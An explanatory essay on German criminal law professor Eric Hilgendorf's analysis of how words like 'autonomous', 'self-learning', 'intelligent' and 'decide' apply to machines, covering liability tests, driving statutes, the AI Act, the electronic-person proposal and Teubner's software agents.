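# Eric Hilgendorf on autonomy, automation and intelligence in machines

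## Who is Eric Hilgendorf, and why do words for machines matter in law?

Eric Hilgendorf, born in Stuttgart in 1960, is a German professor of criminal law and legal philosophy at the University of Würzburg. Since 2010 he has worked on the law of robots, automated cars and artificial intelligence, including the vocabulary used to describe them. Engineers, ministries and journalists call machines "autonomous", "self-learning" or "intelligent", and say that a machine "decided" something. Lawyers use much the same words about people when they decide to whom they should attribute a harm and who deserves blame for it. In the title of a 2012 essay, Hilgendorf asked whether robots can act culpably. A lawyer who applies these words to machines without checking whether they fit may reach conclusions that nobody has argued for.

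Hilgendorf took two doctorates at Tübingen, and both bear on the subject. According to his list of publications, *Veröffentlichungsliste* (2025), his philosophy thesis (1990) studied how German legal theorists took up critical theory and analytic philosophy, a tradition that pays close attention to language and argument. His law thesis (1992) dealt with the criminal liability of manufacturers. In 1996 he completed a habilitation, the further thesis that German universities expect of future professors. It examined the line between statements of fact and value judgements, with fraud and insult as the test cases. The distinction matters in practice because fraud in German law requires a deception about facts. A dealer who falsely calls a used car accident-free risks a conviction, but calling it "a dream" is only a value judgement.

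Hilgendorf's work on manufacturers is the closer precursor to his work on robots. In 1994 he published an essay on the leather spray judgment, in which the Federal Court of Justice had held managing directors criminally liable because their companies kept selling a spray after reports that users had fallen ill. The directors had decided together, so each could argue that a single vote would have changed nothing. Prosecutors were therefore already familiar with cases in which many people contributed to a harmful product and none of them wanted the harm.

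In 2010 Hilgendorf founded the Forschungsstelle RobotRecht, a research centre on robot law at Würzburg. It grew out of a project on robotics and law that he and the computer scientist Klaus Schilling had proposed, and which the German Research Foundation funded from 2010 to 2016. Beck, Kusche and Valerius (2020), in *Digitalisierung, Automatisierung, KI und Recht*, a tribute volume for the centre's tenth anniversary, call it the first institution of its kind in Germany. About ten doctoral students usually work there under his direction. Their work began with licensing and liability, including an early case about a high-tech wheelchair, and soon turned to automated driving. Audi became a research partner in 2013, and Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler followed in 2014 through the EU-funded project AdaptIVe. Beck and colleagues say the centre aims to develop proven law in a way that favours innovation,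 and to set limits to technology where necessary. This aim and the partnerships with carmakers are relevant context for Hilgendorf's arguments about how much liability manufacturers should bear.

The word "autonomous" was in use at the centre as early as 2013, when it held a conference titled "Law for machines?" within a Federal Ministry of Economics programme named Autonomik. In the conference programme, Universität Würzburg's *1. Würzburger Tagung zum Technikrecht* (2013), three talks have "autonomously acting components and systems" in their titles. The speakers were a lawyer from the centre, a computer scientist and a consultant from an industry association. A lawyer who joins such a discussion takes on the words "autonomous" and "acting", which are already in use.

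In 2016 the transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed Hilgendorf to the federal ethics commission on automated and connected driving, which delivered its report in June 2017. In 2018 he joined the EU's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, whose work informed the AI Act, and from 2019 to 2024 he was a co-director of the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation in Munich.

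### How German criminal law tests liability

German criminal lawyers take every case through the same steps in the same order. In *Handlung*, a chapter on the concept of an act in the handbook of criminal law that Hilgendorf co-edits, Roxin treats the act as the thing all later assessments attach to. One of his examples can illustrate every step. Someone is cleaning a rifle, a shot goes off, and a person dies. Suppose the owner had not checked whether the rifle was loaded.

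A lawyer first looks for an act, meaning human conduct that the law can assess, such as cleaning a rifle. The lawyer then checks the elements of the offence, which for homicide include a death and a link between the act and the death. Causation alone would cover too many people, since the shop that sold the rifle also contributed a cause. Lawyers therefore also require attribution (*Zurechnung*), meaning that the outcome must count as the work of this particular person because they created a danger that the law does not tolerate and that danger resulted in the harm. A lawful sale stays within the risk that society accepts. Roxin notes that even avoidable conduct does not meet the elements of an offence if it stays within that limit.

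The owner of the rifle did not mean to kill anyone, so the only possible charge is negligence. Negligence means causing foreseeable and avoidable harm by failing to take the required care. Under the German criminal code, it is punishable only where a provision expressly makes it a crime, as one does for killing.

Next the lawyer asks about unlawfulness. Conduct that meets the elements of an offence is unlawful unless a justification applies, such as self-defence. The last step is culpability (*Schuld*), which asks whether this individual can be personally blamed. Hefendehl (2024) strictly separates these two steps in *Strafrechtsdogmatik und Strafrechtssystem*, a set of lecture slides from Freiburg. An unlawful act is still a wrong if the person is not culpable, but it is not a crime. A ten-year-old who fires the rifle at a neighbour may commit a wrong, but no court can punish the child for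 it.

In *Punitivität und Rechtsgutslehre*, Hilgendorf (2010) states the orthodox principle that there is no punishment without culpability and that the degree of culpability limits the penalty. He is less orthodox about what the principle can achieve. He writes that nobody can measure culpability, and that at most one can say A's is greater than B's. He also points out that defining culpability as personal reproachability ties criminal law to morality. This tie is one reason why "guilty" is such a loaded word for a device.

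A driverless forklift's software might compute a shorter route through an aisle where people walk, and the truck might break a worker's foot. The accident report could then read "The truck decided to take the aisle," although nobody would write that a rifle decided to fire. This wording draws attention away from the conduct a lawyer can examine, which is that of the people who programmed the truck, set its limits or left the aisle open to it. It can cause a more serious error at the stage of attribution. Lawyers often stop attributing a result to one person when a second person freely and knowingly intervenes, so a judge who took "decided" literally might treat the truck as that second person and let the operator go. In the negligence test, the word suggests that nobody could have foreseen the route. The report could equally have read "The program selected the shortest path, and nobody had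 closed the aisle," which describes the same accident but suggests carelessness. As for culpability, "decided" invites blame of the truck, although a court could punish only the people involved.

### Finding a meaning and fixing one

The obvious thing for a lawyer to do with a word like this is to define it, which can mean two different things. A definition may report how speakers use the word, as a dictionary entry does, and such a report is true or false. Or the lawyer may stipulate, for some purpose, how they will use the word from now on. A stipulation is neither true nor false, but it can serve its purpose well or badly.

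Often a word has no single usage to report. A text by a criminal law chair at Universität Bonn gives the German word *Kraft* as an example. An attacker strikes with much *Kraft*, weightlifters have it, believers in a spell think the spell has it, the faithful pray for it, and a statute enters into it on a certain day. These meanings are similar, and some may derive from others, but they differ.

In the middle of the twentieth century, some German criminal lawyers hoped to base the law on what action really is rather than on how people use the word. Hans Welzel held that human action has a structure of its own, in which people set themselves goals and steer their conduct towards them. His followers derived legal results from that structure. Suppose a man wrongly believes that a passer-by is attacking him and knocks the passer-by down. He set out to injure the passer-by and did, so the stricter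 followers of Welzel wanted to punish him for an intentional offence if he could have avoided his mistake. Roxin reports that most lawyers now disagree, because the man imagined a situation in which his blow would have been lawful. He concludes that the legislator must decide how much an offender has to know to deserve the penalty for intent, and that no theory of what an action really is can settle the question. An argument that a machine "really is" autonomous, and that some rule of liability follows from this, would repeat Welzel's mistake.

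Hilgendorf's philosophical background makes him unlikely to accept such derivations. In 1997 he published an introduction to Hans Albert, the German philosopher who developed Karl Popper's critical rationalism. On that view, no claim can be finally proved, so it is rational to criticise every claim and keep, for the time being, those that survive. Hilgendorf has also written several times about how lawyers form concepts. A 2011 essay is about the shades of meaning of "normative", described in its subtitle as a vogue word. A 2020 handbook chapter covers how systems and concepts are formed in criminal law. A 2022 essay discusses "bewitchments" of language in the debate on assisted dying, echoing Wittgenstein's description of philosophy as a struggle against the bewitchment of our understanding by language.

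The 2010 essay shows how he handles a word in practice, in this case "punitive", which critics use to reproach lawmakers for creating too many offences or too harsh penalties. Hilgendorf collects existing definitions and finds that the word clearly expresses disapproval but has a vague content. He then looks for a firm line between punitive and reasonable statutes in the social contract, proportionality, the principle of culpability, and John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. None of them provides one. He concludes that "punitive" is a highly fuzzy concept which nevertheless, or perhaps for that very reason, plays a key role in the debate. He still keeps the word and offers his own rule of thumb, that lawmakers proceed punitively when they satisfy a desire for punishment without securing empirical support.

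His main target in the essay is a bigger concept, the legal good (*Rechtsgut*), an interest such as life or property that the criminal law protects. Many German scholars, most prominently Roxin, hold that a criminal statute is legitimate only if it protects such a good, and that legal goods can therefore limit what parliament may punish. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to follow them in 2008, when it upheld the ban on incest between adult siblings. Hilgendorf sides with the court. He argues that parliament finds interests and threats to them, and turns an interest into a legal good by protecting it. Legal goods therefore cannot bind parliament in advance, because parliament creates them. He adds that philosophers have spent more than 2,500 years looking for values that exist before any such decision, in the will of a god, nature, reason or the increase of happiness, and that no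 foundation has convinced for long. This passage closely resembles Albert's work. Hilgendorf also dislikes the claim that constitutional lawyers "discover" new legal goods, and would rather say that they develop them.

The essay reports a serious reply from Roxin. If the aim of a statute needs no justification, parliament need only show that its means suit its ends, and it may choose almost any end. Hilgendorf's remaining barrier is human dignity, which the German constitution does not allow anyone to weigh against other interests. But he admits that people use the term to demand punishments as readily as to resist them. To limit the legislator effectively, he suggests, as one possibility, that dignity could be understood as a bundle of individual rights: to a material minimum for existence, autonomous self-development, freedom from extreme pain, privacy, mental integrity, basic legal equality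 and minimal respect. The drawback is that one must read each right very narrowly.

Hilgendorf stipulates a meaning here, but he starts from a core of cases that hardly anyone disputes, such as torture and slavery, and makes the concept more precise where ordinary usage doesn't settle its meaning. Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle, called this procedure explication. It replaces a vague term with one that is more exact and more useful but stays close enough to the old use.

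Universität Bonn's *Begriffe im Recht* contains a sharp argument against allowing lawyers even that much freedom. A drug dealer takes payment in advance and delivers chocolate instead of hashish. Whether he is guilty of fraud depends on whether an immoral claim belongs to a person's "assets". According to the argument, lawyers may not define terms as they please because no other discipline uses its concepts in this way.

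Hilgendorf's essay offers no general theory of definition, but it suggests an answer. How freely someone may define a legal term depends on their role. Parliament may fix meanings within the bounds of the constitution. Criminal courts have far less room, because criminal law must be written and sufficiently clear, and the code forbids them to extend an offence by analogy. Usage often allows several defensible readings of a provision's wording, and Hilgendorf would have the judge choose the one that best protects the legal good behind the provision. Scholars can only propose definitions. On this reading, he treats legal definitions largely as stipulations. The dealer's case does not refute that view, but it shows how important it is to state a definition's purpose openly.

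Lawyers can treat machines in the same way. In 2014 the criminal law scholars Gleß and Weigend sorted machines into three kinds by their technical construction, expressly for legal assessment. The simplest kind includes the pocket calculator, whose developer has fully determined which data it can take in and how it processes them. It makes sense to ask whether this sorting groups together cases that deserve the same legal treatment, but not whether there are truly three kinds of machine.

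## How does Hilgendorf distinguish automated, autonomous, self-learning and intelligent machines?

Hilgendorf uses these terms loosely. Between 2013 and 2018 he used "automated" and "autonomous" for much the same machines, sometimes putting "autonomous" in quotation marks. Sharper definitions come from two doctoral theses he supervised at Würzburg, the German Road Traffic Act and the EU's AI Act. The wording of these definitions isn't his, but they help show how the terms can differ in meaning and how his own usage compares.

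Three machines can serve as test cases. A lane-keeping assistant uses a camera to track the road markings and steers continuously to keep the car in its lane while the driver watches the road. A driverless shuttle carries passengers along a fixed route through a town, and its software stays the same from day to day. A second shuttle drives the same route, but it has a model that predicts where pedestrians will cross and adjusts itself every night using the day's recordings.

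### Hilgendorf's own choice of words

Hilgendorf's terms vary across the titles in his publication list from Universität Würzburg. A 2013 title uses "partly autonomous technical systems", titles from 2015 use "autonomous machines", "partly autonomous vehicles" and "automated driving", and one from 2018 uses "self-learning systems". A 2017 essay on collisions has "Autonomes Fahren" in its title, but the list gives the English translation as "Automated Driving and the Law". Titles prove little about meaning, but Hilgendorf probably did not attach great weight to the difference between "autonomous" and "automated", since the list uses one to translate the other.

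Hilgendorf (2015) showed some distance from the word "autonomous" in his slides for a December 2015 lecture, *Automatisiertes Fahren als juristische Herausforderung*. One slide describes a path from assisted to "autonomous" driving, with quotation marks around only "autonomous". The slide also mentions that year's IAA motor show in Frankfurt, so he may have been borrowing the industry's term.

In his essay on collisions in *Autonome Systeme und neue Mobilität*, Hilgendorf (2017) discusses systems that let a car's computer steer around an obstacle faster than any human could. Within the first ten pages he calls such systems "automated", "self-acting" and "autonomous" without defining any of these words. He uses the term "autonomous system", without quotation marks of his own, for a system that faces a choice between killing one person and killing several. On the next page he puts the car's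 "decision" in quotation marks and asks in a footnote whether a vocabulary centred on human beings can simply be transferred to machines.

Hilgendorf's argument in the essay shows that "autonomous" there means only that no human is steering when the car swerves. The system still follows rules that people wrote beforehand. A driver about to crash usually cannot act deliberately, so lawyers had little reason to analyse what the driver ought to do. Someone who programs a collision system has to decide this in advance. Hilgendorf calls this an *Explikationszwang*, a compulsion to make things explicit, and says that it comes with the new autonomous systems in every area of life and work. Processes that once ran more or less uncontrolled can now be broken into steps and controlled, which makes people responsible for them.

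This works less well for a machine that has learned its behaviour. Engineers who train a steering model on millions of recordings choose the data and the aim of the training, but nobody has to write the rule that the model ends up following. Kızılırmak (2025) reports in *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* that Hilgendorf, in a 2018 essay on autonomous systems, suggested that developers could design a system's capacity to learn from the outset so that it does not pick up behaviour harmful to people. On this view, people still set limits for a self-learning machine, but the limits apply to what it can learn rather than to each response.

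### Technical and personal autonomy

Kant located autonomy in freedom and in the will giving laws to itself. Hochmann-Glattmann (2021) starts from this idea in *Autonome technische (Pflege-)Systeme und die Menschenwürde*, a Würzburg thesis on care robots and human dignity with Hilgendorf as first examiner. She considers it unthinkable to extend the idea to machines at the present state of technology, though she finds the temptation understandable, since engineers model many abilities of robots on human ones. She states in a footnote that her use of "autonomous" for technology is detached from the philosophical tradition.

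In *Autonomie*, the philosopher Gottschalk-Mazouz explains how the word "autonomous" came to cover both machines and human beings. It can refer to independence, self-reliance or self-determination. Applied to machines, it mostly means independence and self-reliance, while applied to human beings it mostly means self-reliance and self-determination. Because both uses include self-reliance, it is easy to slide from one to the other. He adds that personal, moral and political autonomy all presuppose a self that is owed respect, and that machines cannot have these kinds of autonomy as long as nobody recognises them as persons or as moral or political subjects.

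Computer scientists include this difference in their definition. In *Künstliche Intelligenz als Grundlage autonomer Systeme*, Wahlster (2018) defines autonomous systems as systems that can reach a given goal by themselves. The shuttle fits this definition because it adjusts its speed and position to the traffic, but the operator chose the railway station as its destination. Kızılırmak notes that some systems also break their task into smaller goals. This widens technical autonomy considerably, but the smaller goals still serve one that somebody else set. A human driver, by contrast, could refuse the trip because they think the route should not exist.

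Even setting aside Kant's concept of autonomy, "technical autonomy" has no settled meaning. Hochmann-Glattmann collects criteria from the robotics literature, including an independent energy supply, movement without a driver, flexible reactions to changing surroundings and behaviour that the designers did not explicitly specify. Some of these criteria conflict. In systems engineering, a system is autonomous if someone who knows its initial state can work out its later states, provided nothing interferes from outside, whereas to users a system seems autonomous when its behaviour is unpredictable. A shuttle that runs exactly as calculated would therefore be autonomous to a systems engineer, but hardly so to a commuter who can predict its movements.

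She also points out that technical autonomy is always relative. A robot depends on people for energy and material, and it needs information about its surroundings to find its way. The most useful definition for a lawyer is therefore that a machine has technical autonomy to the extent that it can operate without human intervention in the individual case. This definition fits Hilgendorf's collision system and implies nothing about whether the machine has a will.

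### Learning and intelligence

Kızılırmak, whose thesis Hilgendorf supervised, distinguishes automated from autonomous machines differently. An automated machine carries out a task according to pre-set instructions and cannot adapt, while an autonomous system can make its own "decisions" (the quotation marks are his) and adjust to new situations without explicit human guidance. In *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2019) bases the distinction on supervision instead. Cruise control is automated because the driver supervises it and stays in active control, whereas an autonomous vehicle can make decisions without driver input.

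These definitions classify some real machines differently. A shuttle that follows only handwritten rules, with nobody on board to supervise it, is autonomous by Chesterman's definition but close to automated by Kızılırmak's. A lane-keeping assistant that gradually adapts to unfamiliar road markings while a driver supervises it is closer to automated by Chesterman's definition and to autonomous by Kızılırmak's. It is clearer to ask separately whether a human has to take part in each case and where the machine's behaviour comes from. Zech (2020), in *Risiken digitaler Systeme*, likewise lists the capacity to learn as a separate legal challenge, alongside robotics and networking.

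"Self-learning" is ambiguous too. Hochmann-Glattmann gives the example of a robot hand. For a long time, engineers gave the robot geometric models of itself and the object, from which it calculated the movement. This failed whenever there was no model of the object. Researchers now simulate many grasps on a computer so that the robot can also pick up objects it has never encountered. Its behaviour comes from data, but this procedure does not require the behaviour to change once the robot is at work. The same is true of Kızılırmak's example, a program that learns to recognise handwritten digits from labelled images and then sorts new ones.

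A system can therefore be self-learning because engineers trained it and then fixed the result, or because it keeps changing in use, like the second shuttle. Many products that receive updates are of the first kind. If the manufacturer collects recordings, retrains the model, tests it and sends out a new version, people approve every change. The second shuttle learns every night, so nobody has examined the exact model that will drive the next morning. Inspectors can test only the version it started from and the limits on how far it may change. Hilgendorf's suggestion about designing the capacity to learn applies to both kinds, but it is more urgent for the second shuttle because nobody inspects what it has learned before it drives.

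"Intelligent" is the vaguest of the four words. In April 2019 the EU's High-Level Expert Group, of which Hilgendorf was a member, published a definition of artificial intelligence that mostly does not say what intelligence is. It covers systems designed by humans that, given a complex goal, perceive their surroundings, interpret the data and choose the best action for reaching the goal. The systems may use symbolic rules or a learned model, so under this definition, which is the group's and not Hilgendorf's own, an "intelligent" machine need not have learned anything.

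Gleß and Weigend (2014), in *Intelligente Agenten und das Strafrecht*, by contrast, treat learning as a large part of intelligence. The simplest of their three kinds of machine is the pocket calculator. "Opened" systems come next, such as a robotic lawnmower that takes in varied data through sensors but processes it by rules the developer has fixed unalterably. "Intelligent" systems search large amounts of data for patterns, react to what they find and store it for later use. Gleß and Weigend call both opened and intelligent systems autonomous in so far as they analyse their surroundings. Hilgendorf uses the word just as broadly in 2017, since his collision system follows rules written in advance and would therefore be an opened system.

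The classification doesn't account for neural networks that engineers trained and then froze, and this gap matters more now than it did in 2014. Such a network finds patterns, as an intelligent system does, but it stores nothing for later, and its processing is as unalterable as the lawnmower's, although no developer wrote the rules. It therefore fits neither class. The first shuttle may well run on such a network. One of their examples is also out of date. They argued that a search engine forbidden to complete a woman's name with "prostitution" would not readily infer that "call girl" is also forbidden. Today's language models usually make this inference without help.

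### The wording of the statutes

The German parliament has had to choose among these words twice, and it chose differently each time. In 2017 it amended the Road Traffic Act to permit "highly or fully automated driving functions", provided that people use them as the manufacturer intended. Once switched on, such a function must handle the whole driving task, and the driver must be able to override it at any time. Drivers may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over when the system signals them to or when circumstances make the need obvious. Whoever activates the function is still legally the driver. Hilgendorf remarked in 2018 that boundaries are hard to draw here as well. If a system is not meant for snow, the driver must take over in a snowstorm, but it is less clear whether they must do so when a few flakes fall.

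The 2021 amendment introduced the "autonomous driving function". A vehicle has this function if it can perform the driving task without a driver within a defined operating area. The technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*) is a natural person who can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres. If a delivery van blocks the shuttle's lane and the only way past leads across a solid line, the shuttle has to stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to approve or refuse it. In German road traffic law, "autonomous" therefore means without a driver but still subject to human control, and neither amendment makes learning part of its definition.

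SAE, the American engineering society, rejected the word "autonomous" in J3016, the best-known classification of driving systems. It published the standard in 2014, drawing in part on work by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute. Chesterman describes its six levels. At level 0 the human does all the driving. At level 1 the system assists, for instance by holding the speed, and at level 2 it can steer, brake and accelerate while the driver keeps monitoring the road. At level 3 the system monitors the road, and the human must respond when it signals that it needs help. A level 4 system can stop the vehicle by itself if no human responds, and a level 5 system needs no human.

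Later editions of the SAE standard list "autonomous" as a term to avoid, partly because it obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside communication. They also note that autonomy in law means self-government, while even the most advanced driving system runs on algorithms and otherwise obeys its users' commands. This second reason is close to the distinction between technical and personal autonomy.

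The AI Act of 2024 treats autonomy and self-learning as separate properties, which the word "autonomous" tends to blur. Under its definition, which Kızılırmak quotes in full, an AI system operates "with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The recitals explain autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement, and adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets the system change while in use. Because of the word "may", a model that no longer learns after training can also be an AI system. An AI system must, however, infer from its input how to produce its output, and the recitals exclude systems that only execute rules defined by people alone.

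Kızılırmak reports two criticisms of this definition: that it covers nearly all software, and that it does not sort systems by their level of autonomy. The exclusion of purely rule-based systems weakens the first criticism. The second is accurate, but the Act has less need to rank systems by autonomy because its duties mostly depend on a system's purpose and the risk it poses. The Act does have a rule on continued learning. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider determined and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This is close to Hilgendorf's 2018 suggestion that people should fix the bounds of learning in advance. The rule does not apply directly to the shuttles, because vehicles mostly fall under separate EU approval law.

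| | Lane-keeping assistant | Shuttle with fixed software | Shuttle that learns nightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role during the drive | Driver watches the road | Supervisor on call | Supervisor on call |
| Technical autonomy | Low | High on its route | High on its route |
| Behaviour learned from data | Often, in the camera software | Usually, at least in part | Yes |
| Changes itself in use | No | No | Yes |
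| SAE level | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| German Road Traffic Act | Not "highly or fully automated" | "Autonomous driving function" | "Autonomous driving function", if approved |
| Gleß and Weigend | Opened, if its rules are handwritten | Opened, or in the gap if trained and frozen | Intelligent |
| Personal autonomy | None | None | None |

The Road Traffic Act and SAE give the two shuttles the same label, although only one of them will behave differently next month without anyone having changed it. The AI Act's terms capture this difference. Under the Act, a lane-keeping assistant with a trained camera system can also count as an AI system, while a driverless shuttle built entirely on handwritten rules would not.

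### Can anyone draw a line if autonomy comes in degrees?

If technical autonomy is relative, and the AI Act refers to "varying levels" of it, a sceptic may doubt that lawyers can separate automated from autonomous machines. Any boundary would be arbitrary, and two machines on either side of it might hardly differ.

The premise is true but the conclusion doesn't follow. Maturity also comes in degrees, and German criminal law still treats nobody under fourteen as culpable. The better lines in the driving rules mark changes in a person's task rather than amounts of autonomy. A court can establish what a person had to do far more easily than how autonomous a machine was. Between SAE levels 2 and 3, the task of monitoring the road passes from the driver to the system, and Chesterman calls this an inflection point because liability depends on it. Between the German rules of 2017 and those of 2021,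 a supervisor elsewhere, with a narrower job, replaces the person in the driver's seat.

Even clear lines like these can fail in practice. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and intervene, had most likely been streaming a television show. Chesterman writes that the car "was operating autonomously", but also that it was in theory a level 2 vehicle. Both statements can be true, since the first describes what the car was doing and the second describes what the human was supposed to do. He observes that the driver behaved as though the car were at level 3. Level 2 relies on the driver's attention, but people who have nothing to do rarely stay attentive for long, and Chesterman reports that several manufacturers planned to skip level 3 for this reason.

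The sceptic is right that no single scale runs from automated to autonomous. The shuttle that learns nightly is no more independent of its supervisor than the other shuttle, but it is harder to test. Chesterman goes further and argues that autonomy raises several different legal problems. With driverless cars, the problem is managing risk. With autonomous weapons, it is whether a machine should carry out certain functions at all, however reliably. When a public authority leaves decisions about people's rights to an algorithm, it is whether those decisions are legitimate. A welfare office's program may be less autonomous than the shuttle by any technical measure and still raise a more serious objection. Anyone defining "autonomous" for legal purposes therefore has to decide which of these problems the definition should address. A definition made for road traffic, where Hilgendorf mostly uses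 the word, may not help much with the others.

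## Can a machine act, decide or be guilty?

In his 2012 essay *Können Roboter schuldhaft handeln?* ("Can robots act culpably?"), Hilgendorf asks whether our basic normative vocabulary applies to machines. A word such as "act" or "guilty" can fail to apply to a machine for two reasons. The machine may lack something the word requires, such as a conscience, which could change as engineers build new machines. Or lawyers may have reserved the word for human beings, which parliament could change even if machines stayed the same. German law lets a limited company own land and sue its customers, although it has no conscience either.

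In the same year, Hilgendorf told the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that the idea of a robot on trial was "pure science fiction", according to The Local's English report, *Do robot lawyers dream of electric briefs?* (2012). He was nevertheless sure that we would live to see a civil court hold a machine liable. The two remarks are compatible because a criminal court blames and punishes, while a civil court mostly decides who bears a loss, which doesn't require the machine to have anything like a conscience. His example was a care robot that mistakes a patient's serious breathing problems for snoring and fails to call the doctor, so that the patient has a stroke. The robot has no money, but he and his colleagues had considered whether the law could require autonomous machines to carry insurance.

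In 2008 the philosopher Andreas Matthias proposed a criminal law for robots, because he thought they would one day answer for their own actions, like a teenager who leaves home. Hilgendorf set this proposal aside, saying that his conference was not about "tin comrades who develop consciousness" and that neither new laws nor a new criminal law were necessary. His claim about new laws is too sweeping even for his own idea about insurance, since German law obliges the keeper of a car to insure it, and placing that duty on the machine itself would require a new statute.

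### Acts and decisions

Whether a machine can act depends on which theory of action a lawyer holds, and Gleß and Weigend test the main ones. On the older causal theory, any voluntary bodily movement is an act. This excludes only reflexes and cases where someone uses a body as an object, as when A throws B at C. A vacuum cleaner is like B, because a person pushes it around. A delivery drone works out its own route, so the causal theory could count its flight as an act. On Welzel's theory of goal-directed action, the flight isn't an act, because the drone can choose the intermediate steps but doesn't set its own goal or know that its flight affects anyone.

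Gleß and Weigend conclude that whether a machine can act depends on how "act" is defined. The more self-conscious purpose a lawyer includes in the definition, the fewer machines meet it. The first obstacle is therefore the definition, and facts about machines matter only once someone has chosen one. In *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, Waltermann (2021) accordingly calls it a misconception that artificial agents cannot be legally responsible because they cannot "really" act.

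A choice of words can still do damage if nobody notices it. In *Digitalisierung und Recht. Bremst das Recht Innovation aus?*, the slides for a lecture in Munich, Hilgendorf (2018) discusses Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put online in spring 2016 and that was supposed to learn from its conversations. Some users manipulated it until it produced racist and misogynist messages. Hilgendorf then supposes that Tay insults a person, P, who suffers a physical shock and has to go to hospital. He lists the offences that might apply, including insult and bodily harm, and the usual steps of the test, beginning with an act.

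A judge who accepts "Tay insulted P" as a plain report of the facts skips the question of whether anyone meant to express contempt. In German criminal law, an insult is an intentional expression of contempt. The words on P's screen may be exactly what a hostile person would type, but if Tay has no contempt to express and nobody at Microsoft meant to express any, nobody has committed the offence. The case would be different if a user deliberately steered Tay into abusing P, because the contempt would be the user's and Tay would only be the means.

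The word "decide" works in a similar way. In 2012 Hilgendorf remarked that systems that stop a driver from racing through a town at 250 kilometres an hour take away the driver's power to make the final decision. The people who set the limit, not the speed limiter, made that decision in advance. When a system has learned its behaviour from data, it is harder to find when anyone decided, which makes it tempting to say that the machine did.

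### Responsibility and the electronic person

In his 2018 slides, Hilgendorf defines responsibility as having to answer for something. On his account, someone (A) is responsible under a rule (B) for a harm (C), and the consequence is a sanction or a duty to compensate for the damage. The sentence "The robot is responsible" is therefore incomplete until the speaker names the rule. Under a moral rule by which only those who knew better are to blame, the sentence is false of any care robot. Under a statute that made the robot's insurance fund pay for a stroke, it would be true. In civil law, then, whether a robot can be responsible is mostly for parliament to decide.

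In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating, in the long run, a legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin (2020) explain in *Philosophische Überlegungen zur Verantwortung von KI* that manufacturers, programmers, owners and users would pay into a fund to cover this damage.

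In spring 2018 the critics answered with an open letter to the Commission. They argued that the proposal rested on the false claim that liability for damage would be impossible to prove. They also rejected each existing model for the new status. They ruled out the human model because it would give machines human rights and dignity. The company model would require people behind the entity to run and represent it. A trust would be too complicated and would leave the liability problem unsolved.

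In his slides, Hilgendorf objects that the critics behind the letter misjudged the liability problem, underestimated the legislator's power to shape the law, and overestimated what the status of an electronic person would mean. He gives these objections only as headings, but the argument behind the last two is easy to supply. Parliament could create a "person" whose only duty is to pay compensation and whose only asset is its fund. The worry about human dignity is based on the assumption that a legal person must have all the rights and duties of a human. The law separated these long ago, so that a company, for example, can sue but cannot marry or vote.

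He then suggests that the critics' misunderstandings may be representative. Presumably he means that if specialists read "electronic person" and think of human rights, the public will too. That would be a reason to avoid the name even if the legal construction behind it were harmless.

In 2018 Hilgendorf preferred to extend strict liability, which makes someone pay even without intent or negligence, on the ground that whoever profits from a thing should bear its risk. Parliament could, for instance, widen the definition of "product" in the Product Liability Act, which then covered movable things and electricity, to include autonomous or learning systems. The manufacturer would then have to pay for defects. Hilgendorf notes that this would leave a gap, since Tay had no defect and learned from its users as its makers intended.

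The EU has since moved closer to his position. Its revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 covers software, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when judging whether it is defective. The Parliament had dropped the idea of electronic persons by October 2020, when it proposed liability rules on the premise that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a conscience.

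Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin raise a more fundamental objection: responsibility presupposes reason, freedom and autonomy, which AI systems will not have to the necessary degree in the foreseeable future. They would therefore reject the electronic person even if the fund compensated every victim, though they allow that machines could acquire these capacities in the distant future. Their argument is convincing for moral responsibility but much less so for a duty to pay, because the law already imposes that duty on car keepers who did nothing wrong and could not have done better.

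### Teubner's software agents

The legal theorist Gunther Teubner also warns against false anthropomorphism but reaches the opposite conclusion. Teubner (2019), in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, argues that lawyers should compare software with organisations rather than people to avoid this mistake. On the sociological theory he uses, a company is a chain of communications that describes itself as a unit, and society attributes acts to it without looking for a mind. Software can acquire a social identity in the same way, so its intelligence, empathy or self-awareness is irrelevant.

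Teubner's legal test is "decision under uncertainty". Under this test, a software agent acts autonomously if its programming makes it choose between alternatives by weighing several criteria against each other, and if its programmer can neither predict the behaviour nor explain it afterwards, and can only correct it once it has happened. This definition of "decide" requires neither will nor consciousness. It also doesn't require the software to modify itself, since Teubner sees no reason why victims should go without compensation merely because programmers still make the corrections.

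Suppose a wholesaler uses software that orders goods by balancing price, delivery time and expected waste, and nobody at the firm can predict the next order. Most German civil lawyers hold that each order is the wholesaler's own declaration. Teubner calls this an untenable fiction. He would treat the software like an employee who places orders in the firm's name. The software would need only the capacity to represent someone else. It would own nothing and have no general rights.

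Teubner's best argument concerns breach of contract. If a careless employee ruins a customer's delivery, the firm is liable for the employee's fault under the German civil code, however careful its managers were. If software ruins the same delivery and the managers were careful, the firm may not be liable under the prevailing view, and the customer bears the loss. Firms would then escape liability by replacing staff with software. Teubner thinks equal treatment requires liability in both cases.

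He also criticizes strict liability, Hilgendorf's preferred solution. Strict liability usually covers dangerous but lawful things, such as cars, and applies whether or not anyone behaved unlawfully. With software, the harm often lies in an output that is wrong by some legal standard, such as a defamatory statement or an unfair commercial practice, and a court has to apply that standard before it knows whether there is anything to compensate. Strict liability, particularly under the Product Liability Act, also tends to exclude purely financial loss. The Act could in principle cover P's injury, but not the income a shopkeeper loses if a chatbot falsely calls them a fraud and customers stay away.

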